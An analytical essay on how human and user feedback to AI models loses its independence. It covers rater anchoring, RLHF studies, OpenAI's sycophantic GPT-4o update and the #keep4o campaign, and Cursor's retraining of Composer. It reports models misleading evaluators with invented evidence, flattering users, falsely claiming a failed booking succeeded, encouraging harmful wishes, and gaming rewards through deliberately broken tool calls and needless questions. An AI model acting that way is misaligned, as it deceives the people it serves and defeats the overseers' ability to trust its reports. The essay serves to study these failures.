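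A perfect match has an F1 score of 1. Suppose GPT-4 applies a label to 20 quotations, and unaided raters apply it to 23, including 10 of GPT-4's 20. Precision is 10/20, recall is 10/23 and F1 is 0.47. If raters who have seen GPT-4's suggestions also label 23 quotations, but share 17 with GPT-4, F1 is 0.79. These two scores match the averages that Schroeder and colleagues found across the 20 labels. GPT-4 and its labels were the same in both comparisons. The score for Llama 3.1, an openly available model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw Llama 3.1's own suggestions.

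Unaided raters found 4 quotations in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. This difference might have led a health department to a different conclusion about how to persuade people.

Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about the quality of the suggestions. They did about as well as the unaided group on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so they were probably still reading the quotations.

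### Why this isn't flattery

These raters gained nothing by agreeing with GPT-4, so they were not its dependents. The worker in Prendergast's model knowingly distorts a report to earn more, whereas a rater who follows a suggestion may believe the label is right. Anonymity and protection from punishment help people who are hiding their views to speak honestly, but would do little for a rater who believes the label.

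The check still loses its independence, because raters who have all seen the same suggestion, like workers who have all heard the boss's hint, do not give separate opinions. Researchers often treat agreement between raters as a sign that labels are reliable. As Schroeder and colleagues point out, shared suggestions automatically raise that agreement, so scores on a routine quality check can improve as the labels become less independent.

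AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with no money at stake declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. With money at stake, people who had the advice still declined only 7 per cent of the time, although across several experiments payment made them override the advice more often. If raters see AI advice, a developer who sends questions to an expert whenever raters say they are unsure would send very few.

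### When raters should agree

Raters should agree with a model when it is right, and some of Schroeder and colleagues' raters may have improved their labels by doing so. A suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they missed. The unaided labels were an imperfect answer key, because the themes were open to interpretation and raters often disagreed. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unaided raters. The two models may have interpreted the quotations better than the raters did, or they may have shared a similar bias, and the study had no independent answers to show which was true.

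To separate learning from blind agreement, a study needs questions with known answers and raters who work both with and without the model's help. It also has to report results separately for when the model is right and when it is wrong. With the model's help, sensible raters will do better when it is right and no worse when it is wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked raters to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Some raters had help from a fact-checking model. The analysis focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker had little confidence. When the fact-checker was right, unaided raters were correct 71.3 per cent of the time, and raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were correct 86 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, unaided raters were correct 61.5 per cent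 of the time, and raters who saw the same material did significantly worse. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

Following a model can make a rater useless as a check, even if it makes the rater more accurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A rater who always agrees is 90 per cent accurate and finds none of the errors. A rater who works alone and is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the model is right, will dispute 75 of the wrong answers and 225 of the right ones. An expert who reviews those 300 disputes can find 75 errors. A developer who chose raters by accuracy alone would hire the one who always agrees.

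Raters also find some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The raters believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Raters caught 82 per cent of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters made no meaningful difference, perhaps because raters were already trying or because the bonus was only 75 pence. All the raters saw figures they believed came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

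### Models that learn to win approval

Raters may also miss a model's errors because training has made those errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They approved 41.0 per cent of wrong answers to the reading questions before the model was trained with RLHF and 65.1 per cent afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The models became hardly any more accurate.

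The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try. During its training, Wen and colleagues had rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate the evaluators' habits.

The explanation for the reading result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and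 made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

The researchers corrected only one of the two versions of the reading experiment and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they cut the passages again, the newer model did not reproduce the original pattern, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they did not run a corrected version of that training.

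The evaluators in the original experiment did make errors, regardless of what went wrong in training. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF often has this result. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

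*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before. In one set of tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Asking raters before they see the answer

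A developer can prevent anchoring by recording the rater's judgement before showing the model's answer. A preregistered study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports this. People estimated a quantity after reading background information, and they saw an anchor either before or after that information. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, the average results would correspond to estimates of about 149 when the anchor came first and 132 when it came later. The later anchor may still have influenced people, since they saw it before giving their estimates, which is a reason to have raters submit an answer, not just think about the question, before they see the model's.

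Experts also need protection from the influence of AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' own estimates with the ones they made with AI advice. On average they moved about halfway towards the advice, so an expert whose own estimate was 30 per cent would settle on about 40 if the AI suggested 50. They did this whether the advice made their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. A hospital that stored only the final figure would lose the expert's independent estimate.

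*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo label sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet, before anyone considers a model's output. A senior expert then checks a random sample and some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagree. Gao and colleagues chose this order partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' results, but did not test how much it helped.

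The model can still influence annotators. At Duolingo, a model had helped experts write the labelling guidelines, so it could affect what annotators looked for even before they saw a sentence. The random checks also matter because checking only disagreements would miss errors that the annotator and the model share.

When a project is too large for every rater to work without the model's suggestions, a developer can give a random sample to raters who don't see them. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, this comparison would have shown that raters applied the label for basing decisions on data to 2 per cent of quotations without suggestions and 9.5 per cent with them. The gap shows how far the suggestions moved the labels, but the developer would still need experts to decide which figure was closer to the truth.

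Replacing the raters with AI judges does not avoid anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ratings moved towards earlier scores that appeared in its prompt only as background information. When AI judges classifying company data could see an earlier wrong label, they corrected 48 per cent fewer of their errors and changed 10.18 per cent of their correct judgements to the wrong label. Developers therefore need to hide earlier verdicts from AI judges as well.

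### AI critics and evidence

Hiding the model's answer does little good if the task is too hard for the rater. OpenAI tried giving raters another model as a critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to find errors in programs. Contractors planted bugs in code and recorded them, so the researchers knew which errors to look for. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

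Contractors who had CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60 per cent of the time, a useful but modest advantage over the 50 per cent expected if the two groups were equally good.

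Human raters can also anchor on an AI critic's comments. The review form already contained CriticGPT's comments when contractors opened it. They often deleted these comments or kept them unchanged, but added their own less often, so they could easily miss a bug that CriticGPT had missed. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a research paper gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are too few to establish an effect, but a shared critique could plausibly make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate.

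Jain and colleagues found that they could help raters without leading them by showing only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from sources, instead of its full output. With this evidence, raters were correct 79.3 per cent of the time when the fact-checker was right, up from 71.3 per cent. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0 per cent of the time, about the same as unaided raters. Showing raters two opposing arguments also avoided blind agreement, but it did not make them more accurate.

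The researchers also divided the work, accepting the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and using the raters' majority verdict otherwise. The fact-checker alone was 87.7 per cent accurate on all 1,918 sentences. The combination reached 89.3 per cent with unaided raters and 91.3 per cent with raters who saw the evidence. But the benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. Showing practised raters the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate on the hard cases. A developer would have to keep testing whether a form of help still makes raters more accurate.

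### Whether stronger models get more deference

If a model is usually right, people have good reason to trust it and less practice at spotting its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 non-specialists on tasks that included hard science questions, long texts and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority of raters 49.9 per cent. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so people had few chances to correct it.

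On questions where the model was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, an increase that could easily be due to chance. They tended to favour the answer listed first, even when the other one was correct. In the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate which of its answers were wrong, so a developer could not use it to choose which ones people should check.

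Xu and colleagues tested only one model, so their results do not show that deference grows as models improve. Schroeder and colleagues compared two, and raters chose 65 per cent of Llama's suggestions and more than 80 per cent of GPT-4's. But the two models were about equally good by the unaided raters' standard, so model quality does not obviously explain the difference. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Seeing three correct figures at the start did not make people trust the later ones more, so a short run of good answers may not change how carefully people check.

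A stronger model can also mislead people less often overall because it makes fewer mistakes. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated the chance that a person would rely on a wrong answer that a model had stated confidently. It was nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

The number of errors that reach users can therefore fall even as raters catch a smaller share of the errors a model makes. Suppose a weak model gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong and raters catch 15 of the errors, while a stronger model gets 5 wrong and raters catch 1. The number of errors that get past the raters falls from 15 to 4. But the raters would report an error rate of 15 per cent for the weak model, which is half the true rate, and 1 per cent for the stronger model, which is only a fifth of the true rate.

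## A chatbot trained on its users' approval: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' ratings. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, but users were often rating advice about their own lives, so they had a reason to prefer answers that took their side.

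OpenAI reported that, besides complimenting users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How the rewards changed

The update combined several changes, including fresher training data, a new way of using ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

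A small change in the weights can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer one point higher, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report what happened when it removed each change separately. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

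OpenAI said in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer. If the answer encouraged them to resign from a job, they may not learn whether the advice was good until months later, and by then they are unlikely to change the rating.

### The warning before the launch

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The model did well on standard sets of questions. The small group of users who received it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one, seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

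The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' vague objection because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

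The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used much the same evidence. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by those ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. If training had taught the model to flatter, users' approval would have risen in the test too. The testers' impressions were more independent, but like a first officer who only hints at a problem, the testers neither named the fault nor proposed an action. Their warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight, because testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI did not say how often that happened.

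The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users also helped expose the problem they had helped cause. Huffington (2026), in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, attributes the rollback to complaints and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise. Unlike a thumbs-up, which rates a single answer, a complaint can describe a pattern across many. People can also complain about answers that flatter someone else, which they have less reason to enjoy.

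### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception or a model's personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes. Allowing other evidence to override users' approval addresses the mistake most directly. The company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should catch advice that people come to regret, but not misleading advice that they remain satisfied with.

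In November 2025, OpenAI also gave users more control over the model's manner by offering a choice of personalities, including friendly, candid and cynical. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, warned that extreme personalisation would not help people if it meant they heard only what they wanted to hear. A user who wants agreement may choose a model that provides it, so the flattery could return without any error in training.

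### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Experiments suggest that many people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had blamed in a dispute, then read an answer that either supported or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either supported or disapproved of what they had done.

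Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the two experiments for which the researchers gave percentages, participants trusted the flattering source 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. In the live conversations, quality ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. That difference would be easy to miss in one person's ratings, but training on many people's ratings can reinforce the flattery.

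Across the three experiments, people who received the flattery also became 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were right in the conflict, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair, so their high ratings could have been honest.

The experiments compared supportive answers with disapproving ones and included no neutral answer, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

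*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with an affirming chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who had the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A developer could therefore get opposite feedback from the same conversations by asking users how much they had learned instead of how much they had enjoyed themselves.

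The ordinary model had nearly the same effects as the affirming chatbot, which suggests that flattery remained common after OpenAI's rollback. Sandle (October 2026), in *Why do large language models agree with users*, likewise reported that researchers were finding this weakness in many of the most sophisticated models. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models sided with the user in 51 per cent of disputes in which an online community blamed the user. But the models tested included GPT-4o and others available by late 2025, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for newer ones.

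Developers can reduce the problem. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut answers that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. If an instruction can do this much, the remaining flattery depends partly on the default developers choose, and users' preferences give developers a commercial reason to choose agreement.

### Training a model on simulated approval

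OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident cannot show the effect of training on users' ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that effect in a controlled experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied their approval or disapproval. After each round of conversations, training made the approved behaviour more likely, and the updated model began the next round.

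The researchers chose four settings in which they expected approval to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | News of success, although the booking system had failed | Claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
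| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant short-term result if the user went ahead | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Users' ratings can mislead even if users don't enjoy flattery. In the booking example, users approved of a false report because they couldn't see that the booking had failed, much as Beijing accepted false harvest figures.

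At first, every simulated user rated harmful answers highly. Williams and colleagues recognised that this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. So they made only some users susceptible and had the rest approve of sound advice. Even when susceptible users were 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately.

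A model can gain approval by flattering even a small group of users, if it can tell who they are. If 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and the other 20 only of encouragement, a model would earn 980 approvals by giving everyone sound advice and 20 by encouraging everyone. It could earn all 1,000 by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it approves of. The harm would also be hard to find, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of including none of those 20 users.

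The model could tell susceptible users from the others by reading background notes about each user. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easily convinced by it, and that the others were independent. The result held even when the notes did not reveal that the susceptible users were gullible. A model usually has no such information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Users' conversations, however, may reveal enough for the model to treat some users differently from others.

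This is the closest experimental link between dependence on an AI and harmful feedback to it, but the researchers built that link into the simulation by deciding that overdependent users would approve of harmful answers. The experiment is good evidence of what training on such ratings can do, but it doesn't show that dependent people really give them.

The simulated users were also cruder than real ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic, and said that an experiment with real users would be expensive and might be unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of raters misled by persuasive answers as evidence from real people, but the later problems with that study weaken this support. Simulated approval was the main training signal, whereas OpenAI used thumbs data as one signal among several. The same behaviour did appear in another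 family of models, Google's Gemma-2, including a 27-billion-parameter version.

### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of it. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

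They then had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, remove conversations in which it classified the behaviour as harmful. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely reporting success but taught it to steer users away from booking. This steering, such as a discouraging remark about the weather in New York, was harder for the filter to detect than open encouragement of drug use.

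Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the trained models' behaviour. When only 2 per cent of the users in therapy were susceptible, the model scored no differently than it had before training. OpenAI has decided to test for sycophancy before each release, which should catch a model that flatters everyone, as the April update did. To find behaviour aimed at a few people, the company would also have to examine conversations with the kinds of users who might reward it.

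### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users objected under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. The objectors wanted the version that remained after OpenAI had removed the April update more than three months earlier.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a serious blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what most users thought.

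The dispute continued while GPT-4o remained available. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models had the improvements people had asked for.

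Campaigners disputed the figure's meaning. They argued that ChatGPT moved people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Even 0.1 per cent would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o.

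OpenAI went ahead. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. By then, some campaigners were asking only that OpenAI publish the model's weights, or at least not delete them. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut down the model's remaining dated versions there on 14 January 2027.

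### Corrupted feedback or a legitimate preference?

One interpretation is that the campaign repeated the bias in the thumbs-up ratings. GPT-4o had learned to please people, some grew attached to it, and they then resisted its replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Training on approval would be enough to cause this, even if the model did not intend it.

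There is some evidence for this view. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o manipulated users emotionally during long conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, the most common reason. But people can also become attached to things that are good for them, so attachment alone does not show that their feedback was wrong.

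The other interpretation is that these users knew what they valued and OpenAI took it away. Of the posts in Wu's data that gave reasons, 28 per cent said no other model was an adequate replacement and 29 per cent appealed to users' rights or fair treatment (a post could give two reasons). A commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complained that the new model struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long GPT-4o would remain available and how much notice users would get. That complaint could be justified even if GPT-4o gave bad advice.

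OpenAI treated at least part of the feedback as legitimate. It said that users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This need not bring back the flattery, because a developer could offer a warm model that still tells users when they are wrong. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people read answers in either a warm, human style or a machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people thought they themselves were, but whether the answers supported their actions made a large difference.

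The two interpretations are compatible because the campaigners were making several claims at once. They knew best which style they liked and whether a replacement disrupted their work, but they were less reliable judges of whether GPT-4o had advised them well, because its answers may have influenced their judgement. A fair test would randomly assign willing users to the old model or a new one, then compare their work and relationships months later.

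The campaign also over-represents people with strong feelings. Someone who found GPT-4o harmful, or hardly noticed the change, had little reason to post under #keep4o. The campaigners feared losing GPT-4o, though they had no reason to fear it the way Mao's officials feared him. A user who thinks that reporting a fault might lead the developer to withdraw a model has a reason not to report it. Lai and Wu studied public posts, so they could not measure how often users held back complaints for that reason.

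## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on its users' reactions

In 2026 the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, retrained the assistant's model, Composer, as often as every five hours on how users reacted to its work. This was much faster than OpenAI had learned from thumbs-up ratings. Most Cursor users are trying to get a program to run, so flattery should sway them less than it sways someone who wants support in a quarrel.

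### From a reaction to a new model

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. They can simulate a computer well, but not the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor therefore favour learning from real users, a process they described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026.

The editor records how users respond to Composer, such as whether they keep an edit or write back to complain. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and uses their reactions in the next round of training.

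The model is retrained quickly so that it learns from reactions to its current behaviour. Reactions to an old version concern behaviour the model may already have dropped, and training on them makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits from the improved version stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often. Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure users' reactions, so the test relied on much the same evidence as the training, as OpenAI's test of GPT-4o did.

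Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

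0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Releasing a version and collecting reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, getting about as much useful help with 210 fewer interruptions.

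### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking, gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score.

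Suppose that success earns one point, failure loses one, and a task has a 30 per cent chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.4 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call in this example would then lose one point, so the honest attempt would be the better choice. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

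In the other failure, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. A good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, so one extra question would not look like a fault. But the reward did not penalise excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate of edits.

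### Are working programmers hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from live use gives a model more flaws to exploit, but argue that exploiting them is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people with work to finish will object. Each attempted exploit therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

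Jackson and colleagues' own examples show that users' annoyance corrects a model only if the company records it or goes looking for it. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably unhappy, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Composer's needless questions may also have annoyed people, but they didn't lower its reward. In the one case where the paper explains how a fault was found, staff noticed it by watching something other than the reward.

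There is good evidence that users' reactions contain useful information. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes users as the most faithful judges of a coding assistant, because they know what they wanted. The team used records of real interactions in which people had marked stretches of the assistant's work as positive, neutral or negative. A model trained to imitate all the work equally scored 54.2 per cent on a set of real software faults, while one trained to favour the positive stretches and avoid the negative ones scored 59.8 per cent. Automatic tests measured this gain, so it does not depend on users' approval.

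But the Qwen team trained on a fixed collection of past reactions, so the model could not adapt to users' blind spots over many rounds. The team also disagrees with Cursor about exploits. It argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that reward hacking inevitably results from training hard on an imperfect measure, so developers cannot simply patch it.

Repeated patching can still achieve a lot if a developer detects exploits reliably. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used automatic tests to reward a model during training, and repaired a test whenever the model exploited it. Reward hacking fell from 36.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent. But automated checks found these exploits, so the result does not show that users would have noticed them.

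Programmers do notice some faults quickly, such as crashes, which no explanation can fix. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users can also switch to a competitor, which gives Cursor a strong reason to keep them satisfied. But when they leave, this does less to correct the model directly, because they stop producing reactions. If the most demanding users leave first, the model will learn from those who are easier to please.

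The check weakens when people stop reading the code. Suppose 20 of every 100 edits are faulty: 10 crash at once and 10 contain a hidden fault, such as a security hole. Users who read the code reject all the crashing edits and 6 of those with hidden faults, so they keep 84. Users who only run the program keep 90. If everyone stopped reading, the number of edits kept would rise by 7 per cent, about three times the gain in Cursor's A/B test, although the code was no better. This rise would not appear as a gain in a simultaneous A/B test, since both groups would read equally little. But users' immediate reactions would no longer train the assistant to avoid hidden faults.

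Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will return to the assistant only every few hours and then judge a complete result. Cursor has since released Grok 4.7, a model built for multi-hour work. A finished program reveals more than a single edit, but it is hard to tell from one verdict on hours of work which decision was wrong.

Other evidence could replace some of users' reading of the code. In September 2026, Cursor released bots that look for security problems and monitor changes in live use (Lalkaka, 2026, *Bots for the last mile*). A failure in live use can be detected even when the user was satisfied with the code, so training on such failures could restore part of the check that reading provided. A security review by the company's own AI is less independent, because that AI may miss the same problems as the model that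 wrote the code.

A programmer who relies on Composer for code they no longer understand has more to lose by leaving and is less able to object. Jackson and colleagues did not compare these programmers with those who still check its code, so their results do not show whether feedback gets worse as programmers become more dependent.

### Which products learn from use

As of December 2026, few companies have publicly described products that regularly update a language model's weights from daily use. Composer 2.5 was still in service in November, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026), but that notice does not show how often Cursor was retraining it. Gradient Flow predicted that this kind of learning would be adopted first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback, and coding fits this description.

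The same is true of an agent that the e-commerce company Shopify runs to answer merchants' questions about their online shops. Shopify retrains all the model's weights daily. An AI judge identifies poor conversations, other models propose repairs, and the judge scores the repaired versions. Human experts correct those that still fail. Shopify estimates that its specialised model could cut an annual bill of $27 million to about $1 million.

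Shopify does not use merchants' approval as the direct reward. It first has experts score random conversations without seeing each other's scores, then adjusts the judge to match their standards. It also recommends deliberately making the product worse in one respect to check that the right score falls. A similar test at Cursor could show whether users react to a hidden fault.

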